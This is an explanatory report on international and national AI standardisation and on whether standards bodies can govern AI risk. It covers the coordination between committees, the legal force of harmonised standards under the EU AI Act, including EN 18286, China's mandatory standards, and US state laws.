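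**Germany** has two bodies, DIN for standards in general and DKE for electrical engineering. Their joint AI roadmap, published in 2020, fed into the creation of JTC 21. They now work on AI standards mainly at the European level. DIN (2026) sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80 and names both the JTC 21 group that wrote the text and the German committee responsible for foundational standards and conformity. Even where European rules block a new national standard, DIN can publish a DIN SPEC, which is faster to produce and needs less consensus. DIN SPEC 92001, on the quality of AI systems, began this way in 2019.

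**China** writes its own AI standards and adopts international ones, both on a large scale. Its official total in August 2026 was nearly 200 key AI standards, more than four times as many as SC 42 has published. A national AI subcommittee, numbered SC 42 like its international counterpart, writes general standards. The national cybersecurity committee, TC 260, writes security standards, including GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI services. The industry ministry approved its own additional AI committee in late 2024. Some of the nearly 200 standards may duplicate international ones, since China has published a national version of ISO/IEC 42001.

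**Canada** adopts international standards and has also done some early work of its own. The Standards Council of Canada accredits private standards developers, much as ANSI does. In 2019, four years before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, one of them published CAN/CIOSC 101, on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems. A Canadian led the international group on foundational standards while it wrote 42001, according to JTC 1's web page on SC 42, and still led it in November 2024.

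**India** adopts ISO/IEC texts through its national body, the Bureau of Indian Standards, and hosted an SC 42 plenary in Delhi. An engineering centre in its telecommunications ministry writes separate standards, including one from 2023 on assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems.

### How the bodies coordinate

Liaison agreements are the most common link between committees. They let one organisation read another's drafts and comment on them, but not vote. SC 42 shares its documents with more than 70 ISO and IEC committees, whose subjects range from nuclear instruments to lifts. ISO also lists 26 organisations outside ISO and IEC with full liaison status, including ITU, IEEE, ETSI, the OECD and the European Commission. Three more, including the European Parliament, may take part in individual working groups. Liaison can lead to new work, such as a recent SC 42 project that came from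 an OECD proposal.

Joint work requires more commitment. For its series on functional safety, SC 42 planned a single ballot with the IEC committee for industrial control systems and with JTC 21. If that works, all three committees will share one text and won't have to reconcile competing versions later. ITU, ISO and IEC also worked together to map existing standards on the authenticity of AI-generated images, sound and video, and identified gaps.

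Cooperation between SC 42 and JTC 21 is less settled. In its 2024 plan, SC 42 named the "applicability" of the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements on parallel work as a challenge. A year later it reported operational cooperation on many projects but only "continued discussions" on the agreements. One likely difficulty is that each agreement covers only one pair of parent organisations, while both committees are joint.

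ITU, ISO and IEC have also held two international AI standards summits, in New Delhi in October 2024 and in Seoul on 2–3 December 2025. The Seoul meeting drew more than 300 participants from 65 countries. Its main result was the Seoul Statement, which makes four commitments. Two are to include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards and to deepen understanding of how standards affect human rights, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). The other two concern an inclusive community and public-private cooperation on building skills. None of the four covers which organisation should work on which subject.

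### Overlap and competition

Without such a division, several organisations can write standards on the same subject, as they have with testing. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers testing generative AI through benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Singapore describes it as the first international standard of its kind. But ITU had already issued a Recommendation on benchmarks for foundation models in March 2025. In December 2025 it approved another, F.748.77, with a general framework for assessing such models, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026). Singapore's description is fair only if "its kind" means something narrower than assessing the models behind generative AI.

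AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may be next. ITU published requirements for agents in 2025, and a new ITU focus group on agentic AI was due to hold its first meeting in Paris in November 2026. According to ITU, the group will write a roadmap to coordinate work among expert communities and report to ITU's security study group. SC 42 has its own plans for agents, starting with how they manage data. For AI security in general, a company may have to compare texts from ITU, ETSI, JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC security committee.

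Overlap between standards gives users a choice, and a faster organisation can test an idea before a slower one adopts it. But a developer may have to run similar tests several times, or may choose whichever standard is easiest to meet.

Competition between countries is harder to measure, because most of it takes place in committees rather than in public. Leadership posts offer some evidence. In September 2025, SC 42's working groups and joint groups had 15 convenors, including those from partner committees. Three came from Ireland, two each from the United States, Britain and Japan, and one each from China, Italy, France, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia. Americans also held the chair and the secretariat.

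China holds only one post but officially claims to have led 78 international AI standards. Both figures can be correct because a country can lead a project without leading the group that the project belongs to. The 78 also include many standards for particular industries, which other committees and organisations mostly handle.

Nationality is also an imperfect guide to a person's interests. The convenor of the trustworthiness group represents Ireland's standards body but is a standards director at the Irish research centre of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026). Convenors must act impartially and national bodies vote on the result, so this does not show that Huawei controls the group. But counting nationalities misses the influence of multinational companies, whether Chinese, American or European.

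Editors, who prepare the wording, may matter more than convenors. When SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects in October 2020, British, German and French experts held eight of the posts. India, Japan and China had one each, and the United States had none, although Americans ran the committee at the time.

Governments value influence over standards. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, criticised the AI efforts of ITU and other bodies. It said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it called for the United States to counter authoritarian influence in standards bodies. China's market regulator publishes the number of international standards the country has led and presents it as a national achievement.

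Countries also look for allies, because a proposal in SC 42 needs votes from many countries. In June 2026 ANSI and Enterprise Singapore signed an agreement on critical and emerging technologies. It includes exchanging views on the work of standards bodies and developing "mutually supportive positions where possible" (ANSI, 2026). The text does not mention China, and Singapore also works with Chinese experts in SC 42, so it would be wrong to read the agreement as an alliance against China.

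A more direct test will come when SC 42's chair steps down at the end of 2027. Under the usual ISO and IEC procedure, the secretariat nominates a successor and the parent committee, in this case JTC 1, approves the choice. If ANSI still holds the secretariat, it will nominate the next chair, but it will need support from other countries in JTC 1, where China also has a vote.

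## What it would mean for standards to govern AI

Governing a risk means deciding how much of it is acceptable and making people keep within that limit, even when they would rather not. Most standards do less than this. A standards body would govern AI if its documents set the conditions under which an AI system's risk to people counts as acceptable, and if developers had to meet those conditions and changed their behaviour to do so.

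A standard file format lets hospital software that looks for tumours read images from any maker's scanner. This is coordination, and it needs little enforcement because a firm that ignores the format loses customers. A guide to testing such software informs developers, who may use it or not. A standard can also support a law. If a legislature decides that the software may miss at most two tumours in a hundred, a standard can describe how to count the misses. A standards body would be governing if it set that limit itself and nobody could sell software that missed more.

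A standard meant to support a law can easily end up governing. Suppose the law requires only "appropriate accuracy" and a standard sets the figure. The legislature then compels compliance, but the standards body has made the decision that matters most to patients.

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) uses a broader definition from political science, in which a standard is "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". By that definition, a Wi-Fi protocol also governs. The narrower definition is better suited to asking whether standards can protect people from dangerous AI.

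### Plugs, boilers and quality management

The British plug standard, BS 1363, makes plugs and sockets from different manufacturers fit together, according to BSI. It also sets safety tests. A badly insulated plug fits the socket as well as a safe one, so the need to fit gives manufacturers no reason to pass those tests. They have a legal reason to pass them, because under *The Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994* the body that approves standard plugs must refuse any type that does not conform to BS 1363. Since the regulations name the standard, the people who write it decide what a safe plug is, and the state enforces their decision.

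The IEC had no such backing for its universal plug. In 1986 it recommended the design to any country that needed a new or replacement system at 200 to 250 volts. South Africa and Paraguay are among the few countries whose national standards follow it, according to the Estonian standards body EVS in *How standards ensure safety of world's plugs and sockets* (2025). Most countries already had their own sockets, and few governments could justify replacing billions of sockets and appliances.

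Boiler codes come closest to governing. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state then set up a five-man board, which published boiler laws in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published its first boiler code in 1915. The code contains rules for design, fabrication and inspection, and ASME reports that 49 US states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it by law.

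The code depends on those laws. The chief boiler inspectors of the states and provinces have their own association, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which publishes a model law, *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation* (2005). Its introduction warns that guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law". The model law lets a board appointed by the governor adopt the ASME code after a public hearing. It also has officials and insurers' inspectors examine boilers, and makes it a felony for a manufacturer to break the rules.

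States can also decide how much power to hand over to standards bodies. The Alabama entry in the National Board's *NB-370, National Board Synopsis* names the 2017 edition of the ASME code but the "current edition" of a separate inspection code. A revision of the inspection code therefore changes Alabama's rules automatically, while a new ASME edition doesn't apply until the state adopts it.

ASME says equipment built to its code has an outstanding safety record, and *Pressure vessel safety*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attributes that record to codes and standards. Better steel and welding probably helped too, so it is uncertain how much the code contributed.

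ISO 9001, the quality management standard, puts strong pressure on firms but leaves others to decide how good their products must be. More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, and some buyers accept bids only from certified firms. Yet the International Accreditation Forum and ISO stress in *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* that the standard sets requirements for a firm's management system, not its products. A certified firm should know what its customers and the law require and check that its products comply. The certificate does not imply a superior product or guarantee that every item conforms. A certified maker of car seats could sell seats that only just pass the legal crash test, because ISO 9001 does not set how safe a seat must be.

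### The argument in five premises

The claim that standards bodies can govern AI risk rests on five premises:

1. Standards state conditions that make the risk from an AI system acceptable.
2. Laws, contracts or market pressure oblige developers to meet those conditions, or come close to obliging them.
3. The people who write the standards may legitimately decide such matters.
4. Standards keep up with the technology.
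5. Standards change what developers do.

The boiler code meets all five fairly well. ISO 9001 fails on the first because it sets no acceptable level of risk for a product. The IEC's universal plug failed on the second.

Unlike the other premises, the one about legitimacy concerns whether a society should let a committee govern. A committee with no right to decide could still govern in practice if developers obeyed it. The argument may also succeed for some kinds of AI and fail for others. For instance, a standard might govern bias in software that sorts job applications but have no effect on an experimental model inside a laboratory.

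### How far its defenders go

Cihon makes the fullest case for standards as a tool of global AI governance. Countries that compete for AI companies may weaken their rules, but international standards bodies can already help experts agree on standards and spread them worldwide. Standards could also help rival laboratories trust one another, because a laboratory that credibly commits to a safety standard reveals something about its practices without publishing its research.

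Cihon divides standards by the incentives firms have to follow them. Firms follow "network standards" because each gains when the others do, as with the standards that let phones call one another. "Enforced standards" deal with harm to other people, such as pollution, and a firm can profit by ignoring these standards. Most safety standards for AI are of this kind, so someone outside the firm has to press it to comply.

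Cihon names several ways that standards can gain force. Governments can write a standard into regulations or require their suppliers to meet it, and large companies can require the same of their contractors. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, member states must use international standards where these are effective and appropriate. Compliance may also lower a firm's insurance premiums or protect it in a lawsuit. Once one large market imposes a rule, multinational companies may help spread it to others. After the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face similar limits.

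Cihon's best precedent is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. In 2017 it had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Firms paid largely for the sake of their reputation with regulators. But the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems, and Cihon expects AI standards to be an incomplete solution too.

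The case for governing AI through standards is weakest for research far from the market. The WTO rules cover products and the processes related to them, and buyers can make demands only about what they buy. A laboratory that trains a model for its own experiments has no customer for it. Cihon finds no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research and thinks a safety standard for it is unlikely unless the AI community makes a concerted effort. This is a large exception because a powerful model could do harm before anyone sells it, for example if someone stole it.

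*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), one of the bolder later papers, describes standards bodies as strategic actors whose independence lets them stabilise cooperation when politics stalls. But ISO and IEC have limited independence, because national bodies vote in them and governments compete for influence.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents industry, wants less than Cihon does. Its strongest argument is that firms in different countries often build the parts of a single AI system, and each additional set of national rules raises their costs, especially for small companies. International standards would set the same expectations for all of them, and independent auditors could check whether those expectations were met. ICC therefore asks governments to refer to standards in laws and public contracts, and suggests that they could accept conformity with a standard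 as enough to meet a legal requirement.

But ICC also concedes that standards "cannot extend regulation" and do not replace governments. It counts attempts to pursue public policy through standards projects among the causes of overlapping standards. In its view, legislatures govern, with standards in a supporting role. This division of labour works when the law is specific. If the law is vague and conforming to a standard is enough to comply with it, the people who write the standard end up making the policy.

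### Critics who would limit the role

In *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), Pouget argues that standards can help govern AI but cannot do it alone. The essay compares AI with children's booster seats. The US standard for child restraints runs to more than 18,000 words and even sets the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. It can be this detailed because engineers know what to measure and how to test it. AI standards, however, have to deal with ideas like the "representativeness" of a dataset, which could be a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question.

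Medicine has similar difficulties but still uses standards. Pouget argues that it can because other institutions work alongside them. Regulators assess new drugs before doctors can prescribe them. Courts hear expert witnesses on what a reasonable doctor would have done, and a doctor who followed the standard may still be liable. On this view, AI standards could leave some questions open if a regulator or court can answer them. For instance, a standard could list possible measures of bias without setting a pass mark. But AI may not yet have regulators and courts as capable as those in medicine.

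The legal critics think that standards bodies may have too much power over AI. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, called CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft law, although its text mentioned neither. A provider could ignore their standards and interpret the law's requirements itself, but following the standards would be cheaper and safer because it brings a presumption of conformity. Standards committees would therefore arguably do the real rule-making.

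Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thus largely accept that standards bind developers, but object that the wrong people write them. Even a technical safety standard involves a choice about how much risk is acceptable, and standards under the AI Act also involve fundamental rights. Consumer groups struggle to take part in the committees that write the standards, most affected communities have no experience with these committees, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards they produce.

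They also describe a constitutional dilemma. Since 1958, EU case law has restricted the delegation of public powers to outside bodies. The system of harmonised standards relies on treating standards bodies as private organisations whose work courts cannot review. If the EU's Court of Justice treats standards bodies as rule-makers and reviews their work, it may also have to consider whether the Commission could lawfully give them that power.

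*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that standards bodies lack both the legal competence and the expertise to regulate fundamental rights, as the bodies themselves readily acknowledge. The best reply is that the arrangement is long-standing and public. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Court has recognised the Commission's delegation of decisions, which is a common way to apply EU law. But a method that was acceptable for trampolines and chemistry sets may not be acceptable for fundamental rights.

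In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin School, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) conclude that ISO, IEC and similar bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and write general standards for procedures and management. Faster organisations, such as the industry consortium MLCommons and government AI safety institutes, should write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems such as testing the newest models. The argument rests more on competence than on law, and draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, with fairness in large language models as the case study.

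Roberts and Ziosi argue that a standard for shipping containers contains everything a manufacturer needs to build and test one, while a general AI standard might require a developer to evaluate a model without providing the specific test. They consider whether newer organisations should replace the traditional standards bodies, as happened with internet standards. They reject the idea because internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, while AI companies have no such need for safety standards. Traditional bodies already have ties to governments and established certification schemes, which can supply some of the missing pressure to adopt standards. They also doubt that speeding up the traditional bodies' procedures would be enough, since these would still be slower than those of the newer organisations and could weaken consensus.

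This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it gives up much of the claim that standards bodies can govern advanced AI. Like ISO 9001, general management standards leave others to set the level of safety. The organisation that writes the test and its pass mark would make the most important decision, and an industry consortium may have a weaker claim to make it than ISO does. The proposal also rests on a single case, which the paper does not present as representative of all AI standards.

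### What would decide each premise

| Premise | Main objection | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards state acceptable conditions | They prescribe procedures and let developers choose the level of risk | Clauses with tests and pass marks, and less harm from systems that pass |
| Developers have to meet them | A firm can ignore a voluntary standard at little cost | Laws, contracts and tenders that require the standard, and what happens to firms that refuse |
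| The authors may legitimately decide | Private experts make choices that belong to public institutions | Who takes part and votes, who can review or veto the text, and court rulings |
| Standards keep up | AI systems change before committees agree | The delay between a new kind of system and a standard for it, and whether older clauses still fit |
| Standards change behaviour | Firms certify what they already do, or improve only their paperwork | Comparisons of similar firms with and without the standard, before and after adoption |

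Bisconti and Galisai answer the first objection by arguing that risk management and repeatable technical checks can give assessors stable evidence of conformity, even while the science is immature. But *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 study, finds that standards for high-risk systems leave providers considerable discretion, even over how accurate they should expect an AI agent to be, and do not yet adequately reflect agents' distinctive features. The two positions are compatible because an assessor may be able to confirm that a provider followed every clause without learning whether the system is safe enough.

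Even a precise pass mark can mislead. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* warns that a system may meet a specification at the expense of the requirement behind it. For example, a developer could tune a hiring tool until it passed the standard's fairness test while making it worse for groups that the test did not cover. The standard would have changed the developer's behaviour without reducing the risk, so studies of behaviour need to measure harm as well as compliance.

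Evidence can settle only part of the dispute over legitimacy. Two people could agree on who wrote a standard, who voted for it and which courts could review it, and still disagree about how much control an elected parliament should keep.

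## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A voluntary standard gains legal force when a law, a public buyer or a court attaches a consequence to following it. The consequence may be a duty, as with Britain's plug standard, or just a better position in a dispute. EU product law lies between the two. A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but if it follows one, the authorities must start by assuming that it has met the law.

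### From essential requirement to presumption of conformity

The process begins with a deliberately general law. EU legislators write "essential requirements", which define the result a product must achieve or the hazard it must deal with, but not the technical solution. The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk AI systems are in Articles 8 to 15. Article 15, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.

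The Commission then sends CEN, CENELEC or ETSI a standardisation request listing the standards it wants and the legal requirements they should cover. The bodies may refuse, but if they accept, a committee drafts the text, the public can comment, and national bodies vote. Several EU officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors", according to the European Commission. They look for conflicts with the Act while the committee can still fix them, but they do not draft the text.

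When CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, it still has no special legal status. According to the European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, the Commission must first assess whether the standard meets the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which prints the standard's number and title but not its text. The presumption of conformity starts on the day of citation. For example, a decision by the European Commission (2026) on standards for digital product passports entered into force on the day it was published.

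Article 40 of the AI Act applies this arrangement to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It limits the presumption to the requirements that the cited standard covers.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the Commission has cited a standard on logging. If the company follows the standard, an inspector who doubts its logs has to show that the software departs from the standard or that the standard falls short of the law. A rival that used its own logging method would have to show that the method meets the Act. Neither company would gain a presumption about the accuracy of its rankings, because the standard covers only logging.

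The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a citation if a member state or the European Parliament formally objects that the harmonised standard does not fully meet the law.

Under Article 42 of the Act, a system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers it, even without a harmonised standard. *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) calls this presumption "bounded" and notes that other EU product laws use the same certification framework differently, so a company cannot assume that one certificate has the same effect under each law.

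### The two requests for AI standards

The Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. It replaced this with M/613 on 23 June 2025, partly to match the final law and partly because the work was late. The new request is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It kept the same ten subjects:

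- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment

M/613 links these subjects to Articles 9 to 15, Article 17 (quality management) and Article 43 (conformity assessment). CEN and CENELEC had to deliver everything by 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, although the request remains valid until 28 February 2027.

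The request also requires the standards to include, where applicable, testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria. They may build on ISO or IEC texts only if those texts are compatible with the Act's definitions and aims. CEN and CENELEC must state in each standard which legal requirements it covers, and report every three months on progress and on the participation of small companies and societal groups.

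Neither request covers general-purpose AI models, although Article 40 allows for harmonised standards on them. Developers of these models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, but the Commission says that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The part of the system that has produced a legally effective standard therefore does not cover the most capable models.

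### EN 18286, from request to citation

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is the first to have gone through the whole process for the AI Act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standard under M/593 |
| 23 June 2025 | M/613 replaces the first request |
| October 2025 | The draft goes to national bodies for enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
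| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation takes effect |

The adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which identifies the citing act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the vote closed in June, which is probably why CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to that month. The Commission took about three months after adoption to assess and cite the standard. The whole process took almost three years and five months.

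Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a documented quality management system with at least 13 elements. The headings of the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), correspond to them closely:

| Element of Article 17(1) | Matching part of the draft |
|---|---|
| (a) Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 |
| (b)–(d) Design, development, quality control and testing | 8.3, 8.4 |
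| (e) Choice of technical specifications | Annex B |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 |
| (g) Risk management | 8.1 |
| (h) Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| (i) Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| (k) Record keeping | 4.5 |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) Staff responsibilities | 5.3 |

The presumption depends on Annex ZA, which pairs the standard's clauses with provisions of the Act. If a provision is missing from the annex, the standard gives no presumption for it, even if a clause has a matching heading and covers the subject at length. Element (e) has the weakest match in the table because Annex B of the draft is marked "informative", meaning that it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

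Article 11 requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Clause 8.7 of the draft concerns product documentation. A quality management system can ensure that someone writes, approves and updates the technical documentation, but not that the test results in it are good enough, because that depends on the requirements for data, accuracy, human oversight and the other subjects in M/613. Those subjects have their own standards, and the one on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was still a draft in mid-2026.

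The same limit applies to risk management. Element (g) of Article 17 requires the quality system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. EN 18286 can fit that system into the company's procedures, but the detailed method belongs in a separate standard, EN 18228, which JTC 21 was still drafting when EN 18286 went to enquiry.

Another difficulty is that Article 40, read literally, may not extend the formal presumption to quality management. As adopted in 2024, it ties the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which contains Articles 8 to 15. That range includes technical documentation under Article 11, but quality management is covered by Article 17, in Section 3. An authority would still find it hard to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission requested for Article 17, assessed and cited. The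 difference would matter mainly in court, where a company might have to argue from strong evidence instead of relying on an automatic presumption.

The company with the hiring software gains a detailed set of procedures that the Commission has accepted. Without them, it would have to work out for itself what Article 17 requires, at the risk of a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company could not use ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way, because the Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions not aligned with Article 17. But following EN 18286 gives no presumption that the software treats applicants fairly or ranks them accurately.

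Companies that sell biometric systems, such as facial recognition, would gain more from a full set of standards. Under Article 43, they can assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications for the essential requirements. Otherwise, an independent "notified body" has to check their quality system and technical documentation. EN 18286 alone does not exempt them from this check, because it does not cover most of the essential requirements.

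The citation also came before the duty it supports took effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until those requirements apply, a provider that adopts EN 18286 is preparing for them.

### If suitable standards do not arrive

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, under two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard, and one of these things must have happened:

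- no standards body accepted the request
- the standard missed its deadline
- the standard does not deal adequately with fundamental rights
- the standard does not comply with the request

Second, the Official Journal must contain no citation of a harmonised standard for the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect one to appear there within a reasonable period.

The missed deadline of August 2025 is therefore not enough for the Commission to act. If JTC 21 has a nearly finished standard on human oversight, the Commission can expect to cite it soon, and the second condition is not met. The meaning of "reasonable period" is open to argument.

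Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity, but a company that chooses another method must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum before adopting common specifications, and must repeal them, in whole or in part, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends in *Common Specifications* that this power be kept for exceptional, well-defined cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy. The argument for the power is that a legislature should not have to depend on private bodies that may deliver late or ignore part of its request. But a specification written quickly by officials may lack the practical knowledge of industry experts, and companies abroad may find it harder to reconcile with international standards.

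The rules may soon change, because in autumn 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, access to them, and the spread of common specifications among the problems behind the revision. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal.

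### Why a cited standard is part of EU law

Much of the uncertainty about the legal status of standards comes from a contract dispute over building materials. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract. The case depended partly on an Irish standard that reproduced a harmonised European one, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard.

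The Court first had to decide whether it could interpret a document written by a private body. In 2016 it ruled that it could, because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Although CEN wrote the standard, it did so at the Commission's request and under its supervision, to implement a directive. The standard's legal effects also depended on the Commission publishing a reference to it.

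The ruling did not make the standard binding law. The Court held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken the contract. The presumption that the stone was fit for use under EU product law also did not determine whether it was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, an AI software maker could meet every clause of a harmonised standard and still lose a contract case to a customer who had paid for higher quality.

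If standards are part of EU law, it is hard to justify charging people to read them. In 2022 the Court considered a directive that required the use of ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions. It held that standards which the Official Journal had not published could not bind the general public, but could bind companies that had access to the official text through standards bodies.

The Court went further in *Public.Resource.Org*. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three concerned toy safety, and the fourth set out part of a test for nickel released by coated objects. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of CEN, which had written them. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but on 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's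 refusal.

The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, mainly because people need to know the law that affects them. Someone who wants to challenge a presumption of conformity has to show that the product departs from the standard or that the standard is deficient, and they can't do either without access to its text.

The judgment concerned a request under the EU's law on access to documents, so a person who wants a standard may still have to ask the Commission for it. The judgment did not abolish copyright in standards or order the Official Journal to print them. The Commission accepts that this route exists. A decision of the European Commission (2024) on medical-device standards refers to the judgment, and so does M/613.

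Someone rejected by hiring software can therefore request the text of EN 18286 from the Commission, while companies will probably keep buying copies because that is quicker. Outsiders cannot tell from the finished text how the committee reached it, a separate concern that the European Ombudsman raised in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

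In 2023 a US federal appeals court reached a comparable result on different grounds. It held that fair use under copyright law allowed Public.Resource.Org to post, free of charge, standards that had been incorporated into US law. The standards bodies kept their copyright, but they could not use it to stop that kind of publication.

### China's mandatory standards

China's system is more direct. The prefix "GB" marks a mandatory national standard, and "GB/T" a recommended one. Under the country's standardisation law, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide products or services that fail a mandatory standard. The government can issue mandatory standards to protect health, safety, national security or the environment, or to meet the basic needs of economic and social management.

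GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with rules from the internet regulator and three other government bodies. Anyone those rules require to label content must follow the standard, which calls for visible or audible labels for people and hidden labels in a file's metadata for software. On an image, for example, the height of each character in the visible label must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side.

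An inspector can check that requirement with a ruler. A company that uses smaller characters breaks the rule and cannot argue that its design is equally clear. Under the EU method, the company could try to prove that its design is equivalent, which leaves more room for new techniques but makes enforcement less certain. Labelling is also an easy case for a mandatory rule, because agreeing on the height of a character is much simpler than agreeing on how safe a model must be.

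Recommended Chinese standards can gain force in practice. Many public generative AI services must register with the authorities and submit a security assessment. GB/T 45654, the standard on the security of these services, grew out of a technical document that providers had used for such assessments. A provider can legally ignore the standard but might then struggle to get its service registered.

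### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly rewarded companies for following standards and similar frameworks. Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, including unlawful discrimination and encouraging self-harm. It gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence is valuable because penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot cure.

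NIST's profile is not a consensus standard, but the law's reference to other recognised frameworks could cover ISO/IEC 42001. A company would have to persuade the state's attorney general or a court that its chosen framework qualifies and that it followed the framework in substance. A certificate might help, but the law does not make it sufficient proof.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 named ISO/IEC 42001 in its text. As passed, it required companies that use high-risk AI systems to run a reasonable risk management programme, and made that standard and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework benchmarks for judging whether a programme was reasonable. Companies that found and corrected a violation while complying with either would also have had a defence. But after strong opposition from industry, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate replacing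 its main duties. The 2024 text therefore shows how a legislature can use an AI standard, but it may not reflect what companies in Colorado must do now.

California's SB 53, also in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. These requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

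SB 53 is one of the few laws that connect standards with frontier AI, but it names no standard and sets no minimum level of use. A developer could comply by describing a modest approach, as long as the description was honest and the developer did what it promised. Still, the description is public, so critics and investors can check the developer's conduct against it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

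These state laws could change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. A court ruling or an act of Congress could make a state law unenforceable, though an executive order cannot repeal one.

### Public purchasing, lawsuits and trade rules

A public buyer can make a standard binding without any new law, but only on suppliers that want its contracts. If a hospital's contract requires an AI supplier to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, a supplier that doesn't conform breaches the contract. EU procurement law lets public buyers refer to standards but makes them accept equivalent solutions, so a bidder without the certificate must be allowed to prove that its own system meets the same need. In the United States, federal law generally directs agencies to use consensus standards in their purchasing and regulation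 where practical.

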